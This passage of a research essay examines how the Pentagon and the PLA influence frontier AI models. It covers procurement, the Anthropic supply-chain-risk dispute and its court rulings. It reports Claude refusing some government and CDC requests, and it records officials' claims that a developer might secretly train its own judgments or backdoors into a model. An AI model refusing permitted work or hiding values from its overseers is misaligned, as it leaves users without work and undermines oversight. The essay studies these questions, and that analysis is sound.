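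Political favour is better documented, mostly because of what happened when Anthropic lost it. The supply-chain risk designation threatened more than one contract. President Trump ordered every federal department to stop using Claude, and businesses that work for the Pentagon had to ask whether they could keep using it. Fortune described these business customers as the larger worry. Poulson argued that the feud had not hurt the company, citing a report that its projected annual revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March. Most of that growth must have come before the designation, though, so it cannot show the designation's effect.

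OpenAI said it signed its classified agreement that February partly to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It said it had asked the government to offer all the companies the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Its other stated reason was that the military needs strong models because potential adversaries are adopting AI too. Both reasons may be sincere, but the first is evidence that the government's displeasure with one developer affected another's decisions.

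The awards do not simply follow political favour. In the summer of 2025 Trump had fallen out with Elon Musk and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts, yet xAI won an agreement the same size as its rivals'. In her July 2026 letter, Warren asked whether Pentagon officials had discussed the Reflection award with Donald Trump Jr. or anyone representing him, but she did not claim that they had.

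This evidence suggests that the government influences the companies mainly through its power to shut them out of government business or make other customers wary of them. That power can affect the terms on which a company sells its models, but nobody has yet shown that it has affected how a company trained one.

### What the redactions hide

The most useful redacted text is the list of what the companies must deliver. The Pentagon added deliverables as the 2025 agreements grew, and the government redacted their descriptions as military or commercial secrets. The redacted section on OpenAI's Mission Models could show whether OpenAI only tests a finished model or trains a separate one to the Pentagon's specifications. A section headed "System Oversight" is also entirely redacted. The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's and xAI's classified deals.

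Members of Congress have not learned much more. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told them almost nothing about the May agreements except that they permit "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and any changes the companies had proposed by 20 July 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also found that the public lacks even basic information about the AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work.

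Even less is known about the intelligence agencies. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the NSA and similar agencies could not use its services under the Pentagon agreement and would need a new agreement. If they sign one, the public may never hear of it. Poulson reported that Anthropic has worked with the CIA since at least late 2023, but did not say whether the work involved adapting a model or only selling access to one.

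Pre-training is the largest gap in the public evidence. The terms that The Intercept quotes do not mention it, but the redacted passages could easily include a term that does. Developers have a practical reason to keep classified documents out of pre-training. A model trained on them might reveal secrets to its users, so the company could not sell it to the public. That reason does not apply to unclassified military manuals, or to a request that the next model be better at a task such as reading radar images. An officer could make such a request in one of the briefings that the agreements allow, and a company could act on it without writing anything into a contract.

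## How far the Chinese military shapes frontier models

The PLA, like the Pentagon, is mainly a user of frontier models. Its purchasing notices name models from five Chinese developers, and American investigators report that people linked to a PLA cyber unit have visited one of those developers. Nobody has published evidence that a PLA officer decided what went into a model's training.

Outsiders can infer less from that gap in the evidence in China than they could in the United States, where The Intercept could sue the Pentagon for its contracts and senators could write to Hegseth about them. No Chinese newspaper can do the same to the PLA, so outsiders rely on its procurement notices, academic papers and American investigations. Most of those who gathered this evidence also have a stake in it, including members of Congress who want to restrict Chinese AI, the NSA, and American companies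 that accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models.

### What the PLA buys

The broadest survey of the PLA's suppliers is CSET's 2025 report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and closely examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. State-owned defence groups were among the biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", firms that report no state ownership. About two-thirds of those firms had been founded since 2010.

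This is good evidence that private companies now sell AI to the PLA, which is what military-civil fusion was meant to achieve. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because an AI-related contract can be for a drone camera or a translation program, and the count leaves out whatever the PLA buys in secret. The sample also ends in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. iFlytek Digital, one of the busier private vendors, is an offshoot of a speech-recognition company that trains its own language models, but those models are not at the frontier.

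A request for proposals comes before any contract award and shows only what the buyer wants. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of these requests from the same two years in *China's Military AI Wish List*, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. In a later article, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they described requests for drone swarms that find and attack targets together, deepfake tools, and software that predicts social unrest abroad. The PLA also wants AI to advise its commanders, who have little experience of combat. A large language model could help advise commanders and read foreign news, but a drone can recognise a ship with a much smaller, specialised system.

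Notices that name frontier models appear in a report that two committees of the House of Representatives published on 20 November 2026. The committees were the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both under Republican chairmen. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of the notices:

- In October 2024 the PLA asked for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use.
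- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May 2026 it requested comments on a project to build software and AI agents. Four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models) had to work on an internal network without internet access.
- On 2 July 2026 it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions.
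- On 10 July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The committees chose which notices to publicise, but the PLA wrote them and had no reason to exaggerate its interest in DeepSeek to its own suppliers, so they are the most reliable evidence in the committees' report. However, the notices describe only what the PLA wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. Five notices are also too few to establish how common such purchases are, given that CSET's sample works out at about 1,400 AI-related awards a year.

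In all five cases the PLA was a buyer, but it may not have bought from the developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so the PLA needs only servers and a contractor to install them. It can also adapt Alibaba's Qwen models without Alibaba's help, as Airbnb does. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States to help with customer support, and that it has never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

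The wording of the notices is also evidence against a close partnership with any one developer. The notice for the hospital project allowed either DeepSeek or Qwen, and the one for the software project listed four model families. If the PLA had shaped one of these models around its own needs, it would have less reason to ask for several. The PLA named Zhipu in 2024 and mostly named DeepSeek and Qwen in 2026, after both had become much more popular. It seems to be following the market, as Emil Michael says the Pentagon has to.

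The October 2024 notice comes closest to co-development, because the PLA wanted to adapt GLM itself. But Zhipu would learn nothing from the adapted copy unless someone told the company what the PLA had changed.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official made a stronger claim, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. The later notices make the count plausible, but it is evidence only of demand for the model. The official published nothing to show that the company helped willingly.

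The PLA also wants more computing power of its own. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed an American AGI programme in 2024, reported in 2026 that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Any army that keeps its models off the internet has to own the machines that run them. A few hundred good chips would be enough to run and fine-tune an open-weight model for a large headquarters. Training a frontier model from scratch takes many thousands, so a PLA purchase on that scale would suggest that it planned to build its own.

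### The visits to Zhipu

The committees said that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. This claim does not come from the procurement records. The committees said the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. Hope, Costello and colleagues (2025) called the Cyberspace Force "a bellwether for conflict" in a long article in *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington.

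The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. American intelligence agencies use that phrase when their information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgment, and the committees presumably meant something similar. They did not say what the visitors discussed. They received classified briefings during the investigation, and the report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published. But outsiders cannot check their claim about the channel the way they can check a procurement notice.

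If the visits happened, the most ordinary explanation is a sale. Zhipu earned most of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own computers, and the PLA had asked for Zhipu's models on an office network in October 2024. Such a customer would naturally send people to see a demonstration or ask for technical help. American officers hold similar meetings with OpenAI and Google, and under the 2025 agreements they may also brief the companies on threats.

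A cyber espionage bureau has particular reason to be interested in Zhipu, however. In September 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee cited an American AI developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) on its own. The developer put the model on a level with Mythos Preview, an American model that, according to the committee, had been too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

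The bureau could have downloaded that model without visiting anyone. If its staff came to discuss AI for hacking, they probably wanted something the public download does not provide. For example, they may have wanted an unreleased version, which would make the PLA a privileged customer, or help with fine-tuning, which would make it a co-developer. They may also have wanted a say in what Zhipu's engineers worked on next, and only that would give the PLA influence over a frontier model. No public evidence shows which of these the visitors asked for, or whether they discussed hacking at all.

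Later reports have linked Zhipu's models to actual attacks. World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, an account of a CNN investigation from December 2026, described American suspicions that hackers had used a tool called Artex to enter an unclassified network used by the CIA and other intelligence agencies. The FBI listed Zhipu's model among several that Artex uses. This does not strengthen the case for a channel between Zhipu and the PLA, because Artex and the weights of Zhipu's models are both open-source, so the hackers could have combined them without either developer knowing.

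Earlier, in April 2025, the House Select Committee on China claimed that DeepSeek had ties to military research and strategic laboratories, including Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in the company's home province, according to Business Standard's *US House panel calls China's DeepSeek AI a 'profound threat' to security* (2025). Such a tie can be a former job, a shared grant or a co-written paper. Chinese AI researchers move between a fairly small number of universities and state laboratories, many of which do some defence work, so it would be surprising if a leading company had no such ties.

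Before opening their joint inquiry in April, both chairmen had urged the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and other Chinese firms as military companies. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) announced the inquiry. The House Select Committee on China's parallel announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), stated that the companies under investigation had already made choices that "threaten critical infrastructure". These prior positions are a reason to give little weight to the committees' interpretation of the visits, at least until they publish some of the evidence behind it, but not a reason to think they invented the visits.

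### What PLA researchers take from American models

Chinese military researchers have also adapted American models. The best-known early case is ChatBIT, which six researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some of them worked at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team fine-tuned an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta forbids such use by the PLA and said it had not authorised the work.

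ChatBIT illustrates how little data a military has to add to an existing model. If each of its 100,000 military records contained 500 words, the whole set would come to 50 million words. Meta had trained its early Llama models on at least a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the military material would amount to less than a hundredth of 1% of what Meta had used. Almost everything the model learned came from Meta's data, which the PLA had no part in choosing.

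Closed models are harder to adapt because nobody outside the company has the weights, so researchers turn to distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's outputs. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents on distillation. Reuters found that researchers at military and security-linked institutions had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems.

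Papers and patents are decent evidence of what researchers tried but poor evidence of what soldiers use, because universities reward publication and many patents never lead to a product. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, judged that the PLA and the Chinese defence industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools on a mixture of foreign models, including those from Meta and OpenAI, and domestic ones, including those from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua University. It also thought the PLA was probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks, since general-purpose models have limitations in that work.

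A PLA laboratory's use of a model does not by itself show that the developer intended to help the military. OpenAI is on that list of developers, though it plainly had no wish to help the PLA. Use of Qwen cannot by itself prove anything about Alibaba's intentions, just as use of Llama is not evidence of Meta's. An argument that Chinese developers take part in military work needs evidence about the developers, and most of what Reuters and Recorded Future found is evidence about their users.

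Chinese companies trying to catch up with their competitors have strong commercial reasons to distill American models, even without encouragement from the military. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of doing so on an industrial scale. World Journal listed Zhipu among the accused and added that Anthropic had separately accused the company of copying Claude. If the accusations are true, distillation partly explains why Chinese models became so good, and the PLA benefits whenever it downloads one.

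China's foreign ministry denied the accusations within days. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reported the denial by the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that it came shortly before planned talks between the two governments. Her denial concerned copying by companies and did not address the PLA's purchasing notices, which were not part of the advisory, or the military papers that Reuters had reviewed. Chinese institutions had published these documents themselves, so the ministry would find them hard to deny.

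### Alibaba and the list of military companies

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, to its list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba sued to be removed. It denies being a military company or taking part in military-civil fusion.

People often call the list the 1260H list, after the section of a 2021 defence law in which Congress required it. A listed company can still sell to American consumers, but the Pentagon may not sign contracts with it and, from June 2027, may not buy its products through other suppliers. Investors and customers also treat a listing as a warning, which matters more to Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, than to a private start-up such as DeepSeek.

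A company can be on the list without belonging to the PLA or making weapons for it, so the legal test is much wider than the list's name suggests. The Pentagon can list companies that the PLA owns or controls, as well as any "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. A company may qualify as a contributor because it has research projects with China's industry ministry, is based in a military-civil fusion zone or gets certain kinds of state help. It can meet any of these criteria without a military officer having influenced its products.

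Two earlier court challenges to such listings in the United States had different results. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, which then made mainly phones and now also trains AI models, under an older version of the law. Its evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder for helping to build Chinese socialism. Two months later a federal judge found the case so weak that he blocked the restrictions, and the Pentagon then removed Xiaomi from the list. The drone maker DJI lost its suit in September 2025. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments, including its claim that the Communist Party controlled DJI, but upheld the listing because DJI had a form of official recognition as a technology centre and its drones have substantial military uses. He thought it irrelevant that DJI forbids those uses.

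Qwen also has military uses, as the procurement notices show, and the DJI ruling makes Alibaba's case harder. But a defeat for Alibaba would prove little about how it trains Qwen, because a court that followed the DJI ruling could uphold the listing without deciding whether anyone at Alibaba had any contact with the PLA. The suit could still be informative, since the Pentagon normally has to give the court the record behind its decision. If the unclassified part described joint work on Qwen, that would be better evidence than anything now public.

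Alibaba is also harder to assess than a company that only makes models. It runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it could rent computers to a military customer without involving its AI researchers. Tencent, which has been on the list since January 2025, also both makes models and runs a cloud business. If either company were found to do military work, it would still be unclear which part of the company did it.

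### Regulators and state money

China's civilian internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, supervises the country's AI models. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, which is mainly concerned with the content that models produce for the public. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they do not cover the systems that a secret military project would use.

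The regulator can change finished products quickly. According to the newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*, rules on humanlike chatbots that took effect on 15 July 2026 require a security assessment from any platform whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly active users. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create such chatbots. The regulator can also affect training, because developers who must keep a model from criticising the Party usually do this partly through their choice of training data and examples. An article by Alex Colville in the Jamestown Foundation's issue on the Cyberspace Force called DeepSeek "a tool tuned for social governance". The evidence that the state influences how Chinese models behave is clearer than any evidence connecting them to the PLA, but the purpose of that influence is political control at home.

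The Chinese state also pays for some AI development, which is part of a director's role. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) described an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centres, and state-backed laboratories in several cities. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that the leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were helping to sustain them. In March 2025, for example, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu.

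State money on this scale gives officials some influence, but frontier AI development in China did not begin as a state project. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese leaders did not see the potential of generative models when the government wrote its 2017 AI plan. RAND attributed most of the industry's growth to innovation at private companies and judged some of the state's help wasteful, including the way it distributed chips. City governments that invest in Zhipu probably want jobs, tax revenue and a successful local industry.

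The clearest reported attempt to influence the training of a Chinese frontier model concerned the choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training while it tried to use Huawei's chips to run the finished model. The company was evidently able to reverse the choice officials had encouraged. The officials wanted to make China less dependent on American chips, which would also help the PLA, but nothing in the report indicated that the PLA was involved.

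Zhipu also seemed to rely heavily on Nvidia chips rented through a commercial cloud provider, Capital Online, according to World Journal's account of the CNN investigation. Tesari, an intelligence company in Houston, drew that conclusion from Chinese business records. CNN could not confirm which chips these were or whether Zhipu had obtained them legally, and Zhipu said in its December 2025 prospectus that it had bought no export-controlled Nvidia chips since August 2023. If Tesari is right, Zhipu gets its computing power the way most start-ups do. A developer training models under PLA direction would more likely have priority on state-owned machines, although a military project could also rent through a private company to hide its purpose.

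The difference between the PLA and the civilian state can be overstated, since both answer to Xi and the Communist Party. PLA leaders could make a request of DeepSeek through the industry ministry, and the company might never learn who had made it. In the United States, a White House official can also pass on what the Pentagon wants, but a company there can sue, as Anthropic did successfully.

### What the companies owe and what they want

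John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, describes Chinese AI companies as "beholden to Chinese law", with some justification. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The agencies it covers include the military's intelligence bodies. If the PLA bureau whose people visited Zhipu does signals intelligence, as the committees believe, it could probably invoke this law. Other legislation lets the state requisition civilian property and services when it mobilises the country for war.

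The duty to cooperate is broad, and lawyers disagree about what an agency could demand under it. A customer's records are an obvious example. Training a new model to an agency's specifications would cost millions of dollars and occupy a company's best engineers for months, and no agency is known to have forced a developer to do this. The law would make it hard for a Chinese company to refuse the PLA, but it is not evidence that the PLA has made such a request. A company's denial is also weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere, because the duty of secrecy might prevent the company from admitting that it had received one.

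The government also has informal power. In November 2020, days after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, they halted what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, that of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The following year another regulator fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Any technology executive in China knows this story, and it probably affects how they respond to an official's request more than the wording of the intelligence law does.

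Companies also have financial reasons to work with the state. The Decoder noted that Beijing offers subsidies and tax incentives to firms that take part in military projects. This money is more attractive to developers of open-weight models, because most people who download the models pay nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. A company that loses money and gives away its main product needs customers who will pay for installation and support, and Chinese government offices and state-owned companies are among the most likely.

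The strongest reason for a Chinese developer to avoid working with the PLA is the damage to its business abroad. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, so American companies need a licence to sell it advanced chips and other technology. Zhipu called the decision baseless. For a developer that is short of chips and hopes for customers overseas, a PLA contract might bring in a few million dollars and cost far more. The companies that would lose the most from a listing have the most reason to refuse military work, or to hide it. Outsiders would see much the same evidence in either case, so it is difficult to weigh Unitree's statement that it has always been a civilian company, or Alibaba's denial.

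Open release is some evidence against military direction, because an army that had paid for an unusually good hacking model would be unlikely to let the US military download it. The House Homeland Security Committee gives a commercial and diplomatic explanation for the policy. It says the State Council wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" and hopes that foreign users will come to depend on Chinese technology. However, a developer could still release one version and keep a stronger one for the state, and the committee noted reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If Beijing restricted only the models that are good at hacking, military direction would become a much more likely explanation.

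The kinds of records that have revealed PLA purchases could also provide better evidence of PLA influence on training. An award notice might name DeepSeek or Zhipu as the contractor paid to train a model, whereas the notices so far have been for servers that can run one. A developer's engineers might thank a PLA laboratory in a paper for test questions or data used in training. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have to publish accounts, so a large payment from an unnamed state customer for custom training could appear in them, unless the government treats it as a state secret.

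## Who sets the limits on military use

The Pentagon and the PLA mostly use models trained by companies, and a company may want to prohibit some uses of its models. In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to two limits that American law does not clearly impose, and the dispute went to two federal courts. It is the best-documented case of a developer trying to restrict how a military customer uses its models. Much of the record appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

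### Claude before the break

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the edition for national security customers, through other suppliers' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated those two limits as a security risk before the dispute.

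Claude's role in actual operations is harder to establish. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, but what Claude did in that operation remains unclear. In Iran, Claude helped generate possible targets through the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models there after talks with the company collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

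### The ultimatum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Hegseth extended this demand to all AI contracts in January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because it thought current law and current models could not make those uses safe. Amodei exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, for three months, and offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

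The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the argument was mainly about who decides. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would reasonably take it to mean that an operation could not go ahead until a company executive answered the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

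Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon, but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. The threats conflicted, because using the act would imply that the Pentagon needed a model it was also threatening to treat as too dangerous to use.

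Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

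Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with the memo Michael had written two days earlier, which described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

### Two laws with different wording

Hegseth made two designations under different laws. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges to designations under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there and in California on 9 March.

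Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The appeals judges decided in April that the harm of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war outweighed the financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why a supplier can be a risk in war

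A model that refuses an order during a battle can get people killed, whatever its maker's reasons. Commanders cannot easily make plans that depend on equipment whose supplier has reserved the right to object to its use. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, made this argument after the California ruling, writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

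Michael went further in his memo of 2 March, claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought one of its limits had been crossed. He also called the model a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. At a hearing reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the Pentagon expected.

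The Pentagon cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Later, in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Neither incident was sabotage. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. Still, an official could conclude that it was hard to predict when Claude would refuse a request or Anthropic would object to a use.

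The claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation did not hold up in court. According to evidence the government did not dispute, a Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone can use it.

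The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral judgments into the next model. That risk is real in principle, because testers can try only a sample of the requests a general-purpose model might receive. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's AI, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

The military has more reason to worry about depending on a supplier than about being sabotaged by one. A company that openly refused, on principle, to sell its next model could do real harm in wartime without tampering with any software, because the military would be left with a model that fell further behind every month. The usual protection is to have several suppliers, but the Pentagon did not have several on its classified networks when the dispute began.

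### The ruling in California

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the law on adversaries covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The law also requires the Pentagon to consider milder measures first. Hegseth had stated that none were available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

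She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two limits had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order against all commercial activity with Anthropic.

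### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 act. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Katsas added that the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

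The majority's central point was that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", which they considered irrelevant. The judges also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case uses the word "adversary", unlike the law in theirs.

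Anthropic had argued that Hegseth could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way. The majority replied that a "clean break" was reasonable because the alternative was a slow, system-by-system review of Claude, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also accepted that Hegseth had to act before hearing from the company, because the war in Iran began within days of the break. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the phase-out, which let the military keep using Claude for up to six months, including in that war.

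Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction that officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith. At the hearing in May, she said that "for the life of me" she could see no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

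The majority is right that the 2018 act is broader than California's law, but Henderson makes the stronger argument about how far the majority's reading would extend. Every serious developer trains its models to refuse something. Advisers to contractors noted in the National Law Review that a software company that can cut off a customer for unpaid bills could also qualify as a risk.

The two courts can both be right about what their statutes mean, but they disagree about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's finding, because he tied the designation to that term and set a deadline for accepting it. His attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military supplier supports Lin's, because the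 rejected term explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude but not why he tried to stop suppliers such as a boot company from using it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gives the secretary of defense "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Courts rarely grant such petitions, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one would probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision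 by early December.

### What the refusal cost

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not cover the rest of the government. Business Today reported that Anthropic agreed on 27 October to sell Claude to federal, state and local agencies at a 40% discount. The company said about 500 government organisations were using it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November.

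Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it about them. Lin's ruling removed the measures that threatened most of that business. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not survive the same measures, or even the months of waiting for a judge to rule on them.

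The Pentagon also managed without Anthropic. Its chief information officer had given offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude, and according to Michael the move was nearly complete soon afterwards. Vincent reported that Michael told reporters Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than either Claude or ChatGPT, but he gave no measurements showing whether the replacements made more or fewer mistakes in choosing targets.

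Even after the designation, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest work. According to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around April. Mythos is an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude "for sort of war activities" or for its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

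In the same interview, he said that Anthropic forbids using its software for weapons development and "battlefield management applications". Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record, under which officers used Claude to help find targets. He may have been thinking of the terms for Anthropic's commercial customers, who would include weapons manufacturers, or of restrictions that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

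### What OpenAI signed

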